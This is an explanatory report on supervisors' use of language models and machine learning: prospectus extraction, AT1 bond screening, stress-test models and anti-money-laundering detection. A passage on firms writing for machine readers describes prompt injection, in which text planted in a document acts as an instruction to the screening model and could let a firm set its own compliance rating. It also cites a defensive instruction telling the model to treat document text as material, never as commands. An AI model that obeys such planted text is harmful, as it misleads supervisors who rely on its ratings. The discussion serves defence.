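An extraction tool does some of the reading that a search tool leaves to the supervisor. The Bundesbank has a use for such a tool in its lending to banks, which must pledge securities as collateral. Staff check each security's prospectus, the document that sets out its terms, to see whether the security meets the legal and financial criteria for eligibility. Prospectuses can run to hundreds of pages, and issuers produce thousands of new securities a year. This is monetary policy work, but supervisors face the same problem whenever they need a few facts from a long legal document.

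Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, tested two openly available language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Command-R, on six of the criteria. These were the security's currency, its type, its principal amount, its repayment at maturity, its interest payments (the coupon) and its status, meaning that it must not rank below the issuer's other debts. The system works as follows:

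1. Software converts the PDF file into text.
2. The language model finds the relevant wording, such as "up to 10.000,00€", rewrites it in a standard form and quotes the surrounding passage.
3. In a separate request, the model receives only this extract and decides whether it meets the criterion. (For the coupon and status, a single request covers both steps.)
4. Ordinary code combines the answers with data the Bundesbank already holds. It accepts the security only if all six criteria are met.

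Separating steps 2 and 3 makes it harder for the model to rely on what it already knows about a famous issuer. If the issuer has a base prospectus with standard terms, human annotations of that document are available in step 4 and usually override the model's answers.

The test set had 145 prospectuses. Two people annotated nearly all of them, which gave 285 annotated documents, 203 eligible and 82 ineligible. Precision is the share of accepted documents that were eligible, and recall is the share of eligible documents that the system accepted.

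| System | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system (2023) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Command-R | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The improvement is large. The earlier system was about as precise as simply accepting every document, which would have given a precision of 0.71. It marked words and phrases in the text, and people had to annotate training examples for each type of information. The new system works from a written description of what to look for, and people only have to annotate documents for testing.

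Recall is fairly low because small errors add up across the six criteria. On eligible documents, Command-R correctly confirmed them 100%, 97%, 99%, 97%, 97% and 89% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 80% of cases, close to the 82% in the table. Both models did worst on status, which depends on several pieces of wording and on data about the issuer.

Hamotskyi and colleagues describe the system as leaning towards safety because it is more likely to reject a good security than to accept a bad one. But about one in eleven of the securities that Command-R accepted was ineligible. Judging from the published figures, which are not fully consistent, it accepted between 9 and 16 of the 82 ineligible documents. Staff who reviewed only the rejections would miss these errors. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Bundesbank would still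 need to check a sample of the acceptances.

Some errors arose when software converted the PDFs, because columns, tables and checkboxes could lose their structure. The models also did worse on long prospectuses, even those well within their input limits. Command-R sometimes responded to long documents with endless tab characters or output that the next program could not use.

Measuring the errors was also difficult. A simple text comparison treats "USD 10.000,00" and "USD 100.000,00" as nearly identical, although the second is ten times the first. So Hamotskyi and colleagues also had another language model judge whether each extracted value matched the human annotation. Spot checks of its judgements found no systematic problem, but nobody had tested the model against human graders. This uncertainty affects the scores for individual values but not the results in the table.

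### The BIS prototypes

Several BIS projects attempt similar work with other documents. Raven uses banks' reports on their cyber defences to answer questions such as whether a bank has a policy on notifying people about data breaches. The BIS listed it as ongoing in October 2025. Gaia extracts climate-related data from company reports. FStech's *BIS rolls out genAI for climate risk analysis* reports that Gaia's first version responded slowly, gave answers that varied randomly and produced invented content. The BIS says, according to the same article, that design choices overcame these problems.

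In 2025 the BIS presented AISE as a set of AI tools for on-site supervision that would extract data, detect patterns and help write reports. The BIS's latest description, *Project AISE*, updated in April 2026, still includes a virtual assistant for supervisors but puts more weight on comparing different designs under identical conditions. Some designs use language models, and others use machine-readable reports or fixed calculations. The project is a proof of concept for supervising retail payments and uses only synthetic data. Its comparison could show where a language model adds nothing to a simpler method, which an authority is unlikely to learn from a supplier.

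### Checking documents against the rules

Checking a document for compliance involves extracting its contents, working out what the rule requires and judging whether any difference matters. Authorities have begun to build tools for this. Prenio describes one that summarises auditors' reports on payment firms by topic and rates how well each firm complies. Another checks whether banks' recovery plans, which set out how they would restore their finances in a crisis, contain the required elements. *Gen AI in action* (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant meant to check bank documents against regulations, which a team from the Philippine central bank built at a hackathon in June 2024. The event lasted three and a half days, so the assistant was an early prototype.

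*Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026) provides much more evidence by comparing the prospectuses of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds with the capital rules that apply to them. An AT1 bond has no maturity date and counts towards a bank's capital because its holders can lose money while the bank is still operating. The bank can cancel interest payments. If its capital falls below a set level, or the authorities decide that it is no longer viable, it writes the bonds down or converts them into shares. Small differences in how the prospectus words these terms can determine whether investors lose billions.

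For each bond, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, the full text of the rules and the prospectus. They instructed it to use nothing else, to quote both texts word for word and to sort each difference into one of five types. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, in *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, give an example of each:

| Type | What the prospectus does | Example |
|---|---|---|
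| Narrowing | Adds a condition that the rule lacks | The rule requires losses before any public support; the prospectus counts only support that improves the bank's capital |
| Expansion | Applies the rule to more cases | The rule covers the bond's principal; the prospectus adds unpaid interest |
| Omission | Leaves out part of the rule | The rule requires a write-down without delay and within a month; the prospectus mentions only the month |
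| Ambiguity | Allows more than one reading | The rule makes a write-down permanent, with a narrow exception; the prospectus has "whether or not on a permanent basis" |
| Contradiction | Prescribes something incompatible | The rule does not require shareholders to lose money first; the prospectus does |

These types describe differences in wording, which are not necessarily breaches, because a prospectus may add detail or use discretion that the rule allows. Lawyers and supervisors have to decide which differences matter.

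A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran each comparison five times in separate sessions. They then merged equivalent results and ranked each difference by how many runs it appeared in.

They applied the method to ten European banks whose failure could threaten the global financial system, six from the EU, three from the UK and one from Switzerland. The 50 runs produced 576 findings. Merging the duplicates left 193 distinct differences:

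| Number of runs (out of five) | Distinct differences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 45 |

The researchers kept the 79 that appeared in at least four runs, or about eight per bank, which is a manageable number for an expert. Around two thirds concerned the events that trigger losses, either a fall in capital or a decision by the authorities. Narrowings were most common in the Swiss prospectus, expansions in the UK and omissions in the EU, but the sample had only one Swiss bank and three British ones, which gives little basis for comparing countries.

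### The Credit Suisse and Yes Bank tests

Nobody has yet judged which of the 79 differences matter, so the researchers also tried the method on two banks where a difference in wording was already known to have had consequences.

Swiss rules require the terms of an AT1 bond to allow a full write-off before the bank receives public support, at the latest. A 2014 Credit Suisse prospectus added the condition that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, or be about to. In all five runs, the model flagged that this condition narrowed the requirement. In March 2023 Credit Suisse received emergency liquidity, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered it to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. FINMA considered that the liquidity met the condition in the contract. Bondholders disagreed, and their legal challenge was still under way in August 2026.

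India's Yes Bank issued AT1 bonds in 2013, 2016 and 2017. The 2013 contract followed the rules of the time, which required shareholders to take losses before bondholders. The central bank dropped that requirement in 2015, and the two later bonds followed the new rules. When the authorities rescued Yes Bank in 2020, holders of the later bonds lost 84.15 billion rupees, about $1.1 billion at the time, while the 2013 bond survived. The model compared all three prospectuses with the rules in force in 2020. In all five runs, it flagged the 2013 clause as a contradiction, and it did not flag this problem in the other two prospectuses.

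The 2013 bond complied with the rules when Yes Bank issued it, so a "contradiction" does not prove wrongdoing. An early warning could still have been useful, because investors seem to have put little value on the clause until the bank was in trouble. Until 2019 the older bond traded at yields close to those of the later ones.

Both cases were widely reported, so the model might have remembered them from its training data. To guard against this, the researchers first removed names, dates and other identifying details from the documents. A model could still recognise a famous contract from its wording, so they also altered the texts to remove the difference. In one version they deleted the extra condition from the Credit Suisse prospectus, and in another they added it to the Swiss rules. They did the same with the Yes Bank clause. They left the banks' names in these altered texts, so the model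 could still have repeated what it remembered, but it did not report the difference in any of the four versions.

This is good evidence that the model was responding to the text, although knowledge of the case may still have helped it find the difference when there was one. The instructions may also have helped, because they called for findings under four headings, two of which were the authorities' power to impose losses and the order in which investors bear them. Both are standard features of AT1 bonds, but they were also the subject of the two disputes, and the researchers knew that when they tested the method. They do not report how many other differences the model flagged in these prospectuses, so it is unclear how much a supervisor would have had to read to reach the important one.

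### Why agreement between runs is not accuracy

Running the model five times filters out findings that appear by chance, but not errors the model makes consistently. All five runs use the same model, instructions and documents, so if the model misreads a cross-reference in the Swiss rules, it may do so every time, and the false finding would go to the top of the list.

The threshold can also exclude real differences. Suppose the model detects a subtle but real difference in half of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that the difference appears in at least four out of five is 6/32, or about 19%. For a difference that the model detects 90% of the time, the chance is 92%. The method therefore tends to keep the differences that the model detects most easily, which are not always the most important. Some of the annex's examples of the five types are differences that fell below the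 threshold. Supervisors could read further down the ranked list, but they would have to check more false leads.

A difference that the model misses is a more serious problem, because it does not appear on the list. Perez-Cruz and colleagues say authorities would need to know how often this happens before using the method routinely. To find out, lawyers would have to read a set of prospectuses in full, without seeing the model's results, and record every difference that matters. If they found 20 and the model's list contained 15 of them, the miss rate would be 25%. The same exercise would show how many of the model's findings the lawyers considered worth raising. Until then, the method's precision and recall are unknown, unlike those of the Bundesbank system.

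The researchers suggest further uses, such as checking national laws against international standards on bank capital or money laundering. Reviewers already make these comparisons by hand, so their past reports could supply some of the missing test cases.

### Invented content and omissions

In Prenio's survey, authorities named inaccurate information and reluctant users as the two main obstacles to making generative AI part of supervision. Inaccuracy can itself make users reluctant, since a supervisor who has repeated an invented fact to a bank may not use the tool again. If an invented fact gets into a formal decision, the authority will have to defend it. The BIS expects invented facts to become rarer as models improve but doubts that developers can eliminate them. It considers human supervision especially necessary for tasks that require logical reasoning, which include compliance checks.

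Both the Bundesbank system and the BIS method require the model to quote its source, so a simple program can search the document for the quoted words and reject any answer whose quotation is missing. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has misunderstood or that come from a clause that another clause overrides.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing to check. If a tool like Raven finds no data breach policy at a bank, the policy may not exist, or the tool may have missed it because the bank calls it an "incident communication standard". The supervisor can ask the bank. But when a summary of a 200-page report leaves out the one worrying paragraph, the supervisor has no reason to ask about it. The Federal Reserve avoids this risk with public comments on its proposed rules by having staff read each comment in full, even though software also summarises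 them. Reading everything gives up much of the time saved, so this approach suits documents where missing a single point could have serious consequences.

### Scanned files

Supervisors often receive documents as images, but language models need text. The auditors' reports on payment firms that Prenio describes, for example, arrive as scanned pages, slides and tables, so the tool first has to recognise the characters. Small errors at this stage, such as a lost decimal point or a tick attached to the wrong box, can change the answer even when the language model reasons correctly. Poor scans also make it harder to detect invented content by checking quotations against the source, because a correct quotation may not match the garbled text.

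This work appears unfinished even at a large authority. The Federal Reserve's inventory listed a Board tool in use for extracting column names from PDF reports, and another still in development for extracting text from images. Hamotskyi and colleagues think models that process the page as an image could avoid some of these errors. Supervisors could avoid more of them by asking firms for the original files.

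### Firms writing for machine readers

The tests described so far used documents whose writers had no reason to expect a language model to screen them, such as the prospectus Credit Suisse's lawyers wrote in 2014. Once banks know that supervisors use these tools, they have an incentive to word their documents with the tools in mind.

Firms can tailor documents to these tools without stating anything false. If a tool checks whether a recovery plan contains certain elements, a bank can add a heading for each one and write very little under it. One authority in Prenio's survey is developing a tool that uses board minutes to measure how far each director dominates the discussion and how varied the opinions are. A company secretary who learns of this can record more questions from quieter directors without any change in how the board works. Firms have always tailored documents to supervisors'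 checklists, but a model that checks whether an element is present may miss a hollow section that an experienced reader might notice.

Clearer headings and consistent terms also help human readers, so supervisors would not want to discourage all writing of this kind. They can compare what a firm writes with evidence that is harder for the firm to tailor, such as its reported data, interviews with directors or inspection results. They can also have staff read a random sample of documents in full, including some the tool rated highly. The sample would show whether a tool that did well in its first tests still works after firms have adapted to it.

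A firm, or someone who tampers with its files, could also insert text that acts as an instruction to the model. The BIS lists this among the risks that AISE has to deal with. The Bundesbank system instructs its model to treat everything in a prospectus as material to analyse and never as a command, which helps, but a model may not always follow such instructions. The damage depends on how the tool is used. A manipulated document might escape attention for a while if the tool only picks out passages for a supervisor to read, but it could in effect let the firm set its own rating if the tool rates compliance and nobody checks the result.

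## Using machine learning in stress tests

A stress test estimates how much capital each bank would have left if trouble arrived, whereas an early-warning model estimates how likely that trouble is. In the United States, stress test results help set how much capital a large bank must hold, so an error in the models can change how much the bank lends or pays out to shareholders.

The US first used stress tests in 2009, when Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), was at the Treasury. His *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) describes those first tests as an improvised measure to restore confidence in the banks. The Fed now runs a test every year, and the 2026 round covered 32 banks, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

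### From scenario to capital ratio

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, describes how the test works:

1. **Scenario.** The Fed sets a path for 28 economic and financial variables, including unemployment. In the 2026 scenario, US unemployment peaked at 10%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices.
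2. **Losses.** Models translate the scenario into losses on each bank's loans, securities and trading positions.
3. **Income.** Other models project what the bank would earn from interest and fees, minus its running costs.
4. **Capital ratio.** The Fed combines income and losses, adjusts for tax and other items, and divides the remaining capital by risk-weighted assets.

The Fed uses 21 component models and projects the results over nine quarters. It assumes each bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank cannot pass by cutting lending when the economy needs credit.

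For most types of loan, the loss in each quarter is

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Loss given default is the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover, and exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default.

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion. It starts with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 12%. This example covers one year and ignores tax and dividends.

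| | Normal year | Stress scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 2% | 6% |
| Loss given default | 40% | 45% |
| Expected loan loss | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Income before losses | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Trading loss | 0 | 1.0 |
| Change in capital | +1.2 | −2.5 |
| Capital at the end of the year | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Capital ratio | 13.2% | 9.5% |

The Fed turns this result into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. It takes the fall in the capital ratio from the start to the lowest point, here 2.5 percentage points, and adds four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. If the bank plans to pay $0.6 billion in dividends, its buffer is 3.1%, which is added to its minimum ratio.

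Small modelling choices therefore affect how much capital a bank needs. If the loss model had estimated the probability of default at 5% instead of 6%, the expected loss would have been $2.25 billion, the buffer would have been 2.65%, and the bank would have needed $450 million less capital.

### Where machine learning can help

Authorities already use machine learning to check the kind of data that stress tests depend on. Its use in the later steps of a stress test is still mostly at the research stage.

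The Fed collects up to 17 filings a year from each bank for its stress tests, and some include details of individual loans. An isolation forest could search these filings for errors, as one already does in the Central Bank of Brazil's credit register. Brazil's ADAM could correct the starting point of a test by finding loans whose losses a bank has understated. The Central Bank of Brazil uses both tools for everyday supervision rather than stress tests.

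Checking submissions matters even more in the euro area, where banks project their own losses under common rules and supervisors challenge the results. A language model could compare the banks' explanations of their methods and flag unusual assumptions. In the United States there would be fewer explanations to compare, because the Fed proposed in 2025 to drop most of the standard documents in which banks explain their projections. The Fed considered many of these documents outdated or unnecessary.

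Scenario design is harder because the variables have to move together believably. The Fed generally chooses a path for unemployment and then sets other measures of economic activity to match, guided by past recessions. Its market shock has included more than 20,000 changes in prices and other risk factors. Some came from statistical models and the rest from simple rules. The 2025 proposal cut the number the Fed publishes to about 2,300.

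A generative model trained on market history could produce thousands of possible shocks, and supervisors could search for the ones that would hurt a particular bank most. They could also use forecasts such as Aldasoro and colleagues' estimates of the worst one-in-ten outcomes to judge whether a scenario is severe enough. Both uses are at the research stage. A model that learns from past crises will tend to recombine them, so supervisors would still have to invent scenarios with no precedent.

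Machine learning matters most in the models that project losses. The Fed mostly uses conventional statistical models, including regressions, which estimate how an outcome such as the default rate has changed with other variables. A random forest or neural network could find combinations of variables that matter without anyone specifying them. For example, borrowers who have both a large mortgage relative to their home's value and a variable interest rate may default far more often than either fact alone would suggest. A regression captures this only if someone adds a term for the combination.

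Machine learning might also help simulate deposit runs, which a capital test like the Fed's does not cover. In November 2024 the FSB warned that disinformation campaigns using generative AI could trigger bank runs, according to the BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025).

To simulate a bank run, researchers could write profiles of several thousand depositors, including some with balances above the deposit insurance limit. They would give a language model each profile along with a false rumour about the bank, and ask whether that person would withdraw their money. In later rounds, the prompt would also state how many others had already left. If the bank had $10 billion of uninsured deposits and $4 billion of cash, it would run out of cash once depositors had withdrawn 40% of those deposits. Supervisors could then compare what happens if the bank denies the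 rumour after an hour or after a day.

This is also a research method. Its results depend on how well a language model imitates frightened people, and there are few real runs to compare the results with.

### Predicting beyond the training data

A severe scenario is meant to be worse than most of what banks have experienced, so a loss model has to predict losses outside the range of its training data. Methods that fit past data equally well can then produce very different estimates.

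Suppose a bank has five years of records:

| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Decision trees and random forests cannot predict a default rate higher than the highest in their training data, because their predictions are averages of past outcomes. The stress scenario has unemployment at 10%. A decision tree groups that with the worst year in the records and predicts a default rate of 4.0%, and it would predict the same rate if unemployment were 15%. A random forest would usually predict slightly less, because the random samples for some of its trees leave out the worst year.

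A linear regression fits a straight line:

default rate = 2.24 + 0.74 × (unemployment − 6)

At 10% unemployment, the line predicts a default rate of 5.2%. But default rates often rise faster as conditions get worse, so modellers commonly fit a line to the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. In this example, each extra point of unemployment multiplies the odds by about 1.4, and the predicted default rate at 10% unemployment is 7.8%.

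A neural network's answer depends on its design. The output of many networks is a series of straight segments, and the last segment continues in a straight line beyond the final bend. If the final bend is at 7% unemployment, the line rises by 1.2 points for each point of unemployment and reaches 6.4%. If the final bend is at 7.5%, the last segment can be steeper and reach 7.2%. Both networks fit all five years exactly. The random numbers used to start training may determine which one results.

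The last column applies each prediction to $100 billion of loans with a loss given default of 45%:

| Model | Predicted default rate | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| Linear regression | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Neural network, last bend at 7% | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| Neural network, last bend at 7.5% | 7.2% | 3.2 |
| Log-odds regression | 7.8% | 3.5 |

The lowest and highest losses differ by $1.7 billion, or 1.7 percentage points of the capital ratio for the bank in the earlier example. Five years of data are not enough to tell which model is right. If the weakest borrowers had all defaulted by the time unemployment reached 8%, the true figure might be closer to the straight line. The advantage of a regression is that others can examine and dispute its assumption about what happens beyond the data, because it is written down in a single formula.

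More data would help only if it came from comparable crises. When the Fed looked for past downturns to base the foreign part of its scenarios on, it found only one recent global recession with financial causes, the 2007–09 crisis. It decided to use that crisis alone and to allow a range around each value. The Fed also acknowledges that relying on historical relationships may weaken its loss models.

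The pandemic shows how extra data can mislead. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, but government support helped many borrowers keep paying. A decision tree trained on both periods might predict that defaults fall once unemployment passes 11% or 12%. Modellers can prevent this by requiring that the predicted default rate never falls as unemployment rises, but that rule does not determine how far the rate should rise in conditions worse than the worst year on record.

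A more promising approach is to use a tree-based model to rank borrowers by risk and a regression to estimate how much the downturn raises default rates overall. The tree-based model can learn from banks' records of millions of loans, so a new borrower's income, debts and collateral usually fall within the range of past cases. But some groups of borrowers may suffer much more than others in a severe recession, and the data cover few recessions that could show which ones.

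Random forests did best in the studies of market stress and of UK banks, but those results are only partly useful for stress tests. The studies compared forecasts with what later happened, whereas most stress scenarios never happen, so nobody can check the projected losses directly.

The closest substitute would be to train each model on data up to 2006, give it the actual path of unemployment and house prices in 2007–09, and compare its projections with the losses banks then made. There is little public evidence of this kind, so for now the case for replacing regressions with machine learning in this step rests mainly on its results in other tasks.

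### Why the Fed kept its models partly secret

A bank that knows how the supervisor's model works can adjust its business to get a better result. This has been the main issue in a long dispute over how much the Fed should publish about its models. Since 2019 the Fed had disclosed their structure, their main variables and loss rates for some hypothetical portfolios, but not the full equations.

Suppose the Fed's model projects a loss of 3% on two types of loan, A and B. A bank's own analysts expect 3% on A but 5% on B, which pays more interest. If the bank knows the model, it can move $20 billion from A to B without changing its capital requirement, but its likely loss in a downturn rises by $400 million. If all 32 banks did this, the extra loss would be $12.8 billion, all of it from one type of loan.

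In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to make shifts of this kind. He also warns of "window dressing", in which a bank makes its balance sheet look safer on the test date, and of temporary hedges that would be hard to maintain in a real crisis. In a speech, he compared full disclosure to handing out the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

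A related danger is what the Fed calls a "model monoculture". If the Fed's model determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank has less reason to pay for an independent model and may copy the Fed's. In the example, nobody would then produce the 5% estimate that reveals the error. The Fed's 2025 proposal cites a 2013 speech on stress testing by Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, among its sources on this risk.

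Publication can also make a model slow to change, because the Fed has to consult on each important revision. The proposal cites the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages, as an example of a model that became outdated. Their regulator had left its published model largely unchanged for years before the government took control of both companies in 2008.

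### The case for publishing them

Banks argued that keeping the models secret was unfair and made their capital requirements hard to predict. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Fed. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. Some Fed governors had favoured more disclosure for years, including Randal Quarles, who was its head of supervision from 2017 to 2021.

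Michelle Bowman, who now holds that post, said that regulated firms should face clear and transparent rules and that disclosure would promote due process, according to RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). She also criticised the test for "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). That criticism may be too strong, since Goldman Sachs won an appeal in 2024. But the appeal supports another argument for disclosure, that outsiders can find faults. The Fed cites the case as an example of feedback on its income model.

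The Federal Reserve also expects other benefits. Banks that can predict their requirements may be more willing to lend, and investors could better judge a bank's risks and press it to reduce them. The evidence that investor pressure has this effect is mixed. Some of the research the Fed cites suggests that banks took less risk after stress tests mainly because supervisors were scrutinising them, and less because of what became public.

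Keeping stress test models secret has drawbacks even if it stops banks from gaming the test. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), a theoretical paper that the Fed also cites, Leitner and Williams show that banks may avoid socially useful investments when they fear failing a test they cannot predict. A supervisor can offset this by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be better.

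### What the Fed proposed and decided

In October 2025 the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to do this every year and to consult the public on scenarios and material model changes before using them. It listed reduced flexibility and model monoculture among the drawbacks but concluded that the benefits were greater.

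Barr voted against the proposal, partly because the Fed was changing the models at the same time. According to his statement, the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed presented its new income model as largely offsetting this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model relied partly on the industry's own estimates of income and expenses, which banks would have reason to make more optimistic. He also noted that the Fed had not tried to estimate how much such gaming would reduce capital.

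To keep banks from adjusting their holdings in response to the draft scenarios, the proposal moved the date of the balance sheets used in the test from 31 December to 30 September, before the Fed publishes those scenarios. This makes the data three months older. The Fed would also be able to apply the market shock to trading positions on any date in a full year instead of a five-month window, which makes window dressing harder. Neither change prevents a bank from gradually moving into loans whose losses the published models underestimate.

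In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate them using models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying that the freeze kept the buffers at outdated levels. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the June test then produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since 2020. This is weak evidence that the banks were stronger, because Barr had described the scenario proposed for 2026 as mild by past standards.

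The Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to 鲍's Chinese-language news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the rules largely follow the proposals, including yearly consultation on scenarios and material model changes. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

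From 2028 the Fed will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest test results. It expects the reforms to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. A simple calculation gives a similar figure, because when a new result replaces the one from two years earlier, the average changes by half the difference between them. If results vary independently around a stable level, this halves the typical yearly change. The disadvantage is that the buffer responds more slowly when a bank becomes riskier. If the bank's result rises from 3% to 5%, its buffer goes up to only 4% in the first year.

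Barr cast the only vote against. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, made a more basic criticism, arguing that the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. That would remove much of banks' reason to game the test, but supervisors would need another way to ensure that banks hold enough capital.

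### What predictability would mean for AI models

The dispute concerns mostly conventional statistics, but the same problem would arise if a machine-learning model helped to set capital requirements. Complexity would offer little protection, because a bank could exploit a published neural network without understanding it. The bank could run the network on thousands of possible portfolios and choose the one with the lowest requirement.

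Decision trees would also tempt banks to tailor their lending to the model, because the trees' predictions jump at fixed thresholds. Suppose a tree gives mortgages a 6% probability of default if the loan is more than 80% of the home's value and 3% otherwise. With a loss given default of 45%, the projected loss falls from 2.7% to 1.35% when the loan drops from 80.1% to 79.9% of the home's value. Banks would have a strong reason to lend just below the threshold, even though the two loans are almost equally risky. With a smooth regression curve, the same change would reduce the projected loss much less. A random forest averages many thresholds, so the reduction would be somewhere between the two.

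Publishing a neural network would also do less for fairness than publishing a regression. A bank can read a regression's coefficients and argue that one of them is too high. It would find little to dispute in a list of a million network weights, although it could still test how the output responds to different inputs. The supervisor could give up the protection of secrecy without gaining much accountability.

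Keeping the model secret would not fully solve the problem either, since banks see their own results every year and can use them to estimate how the model treats different assets. Retraining the model may not help for some time, because losses on newly popular loans might not appear until the next downturn.

Supervisors can look for tailoring in the meantime. They could keep a second, unpublished model and check whether banks' holdings are growing fastest in the assets for which it projects much higher losses than the published model does. They could also compare the published model's projections with the banks' own estimates, if banks still have a reason to make independent ones.

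## Detecting money laundering, fraud and market abuse

A large payment system can carry millions of payments a day, and only a tiny share of them involve crime. Criminals launder money by moving it through accounts and businesses until its source looks legitimate. *Project Aurora* (2023), a BIS report on a prototype for detecting laundering, puts the amount laundered each year at 2% to 5% of world output, and the share of it that authorities seize at about 1%. Both figures are rough because nobody can count the laundering that succeeds.

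### Why most alerts are false

Banks do most of the daily monitoring, largely with fixed rules. A rule might raise an alert on any large cash deposit or any transfer to a high-risk country. Launderers can avoid the cash rule by splitting the money into small deposits (smurfing), while someone who deposits the cash from selling a car triggers an alert.

As with early warnings of bank distress, even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alerts when the problem is rare. Suppose that a system checks 10 million payments, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are illicit. It catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the 9.99 million clean payments. The last column shows what happens if a better model cuts the false alerts by 80%:

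| | Original system | 80% fewer false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments caught | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Illicit payments missed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| False alerts | 199,800 | 39,960 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 96% | 83% |
| Hours of review, at 30 minutes per alert | 103,900 | 23,980 |

The better model cuts the review work by more than three quarters, but five out of six alerts are still false. Catching more illicit payments would barely reduce the share of false alerts. If the original system caught all 10,000 illicit payments, 95% of its alerts would still be false. For half of its alerts to be correct, the original system could flag only 0.08% of clean payments, one twenty-fifth of the share it flags now.

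Some crimes are much rarer than one in 1,000. Money mules are people who move criminal money through their accounts, sometimes without knowing it. Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection*, which describes a project with a large Indian bank, puts true positives at less than 0.0035% of cases. At that rate, 10 million accounts would include fewer than 350 mules. A system with the same error rates as before would catch up to 280 of them and flag about 200,000 innocent customers, so at best about one alert in 700 would be right.

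A bank risks a penalty if it misses a launderer, so it may report anything doubtful to the financial intelligence unit, which then has to sort through the reports. The bank may also drop customers who generate too many alerts. The BIS says that some banks have withdrawn from whole markets, particularly in smaller or poorer countries, partly because of the cost of anti-money-laundering checks.

### Scoring an account by the payments around it

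A bank knows who its customers are but sees only the payments that enter or leave their accounts. The operator of a payment system, often a central bank, can follow money between banks but has little information about the customers. Graph neural networks can use both sets of data together.

Suppose P, a customer of bank A, makes five cash deposits, each just below the amount at which the bank must report it. P sends the money to Q at bank B. Within hours, Q sends it to R at bank C, who withdraws it in cash. Bank B has another customer, S, who receives wages and immediately pays most of them to a landlord. To bank B, Q and S look alike, because money leaves both accounts soon after it arrives.

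Each bank first scores its own customers from what it knows. A very simple network then updates the scores in rounds:

new score = current score + ½ × average current score of the linked accounts

In this example, the employer and the landlord start at 0 and deal only with S.

| Account | Bank | Bank's own score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
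| Q | B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| R | C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| S | B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

With an alert threshold of 0.6, no bank working alone would flag any of these customers. After two rounds, the network flags the whole chain and does not flag S. Q's score rises because both neighbours look slightly odd.

A real graph neural network learns from labelled cases how much weight to give each neighbour, and it can use the direction, size and timing of payments. But it shares the simple version's basic weakness of scoring people partly by whom they deal with, so someone who sells a used phone to Q will also get a higher score.

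### What Project Aurora tested

The BIS Innovation Hub tested this approach in Project Aurora. Real payment data are confidential and spread across many banks, so the team generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 institutions. It first mapped who would normally pay whom, such as employers paying staff, and then simulated the payments. It compared the overall patterns in the simulated payments with real statistics.

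The team then planted laundering schemes in the data. In some, money from one account spread through several layers of accounts and came together again at the end, with mules taking a small cut at each step. Others used smurfing.

The team compared a set of rules with four machine-learning models: a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, a graph neural network and an isolation forest (the method Brazil uses to find errors in loan data). It ran each on three views of the payments. In the first, each institution saw only its own data. The second combined the data within each country, and the third combined the data from all six countries.

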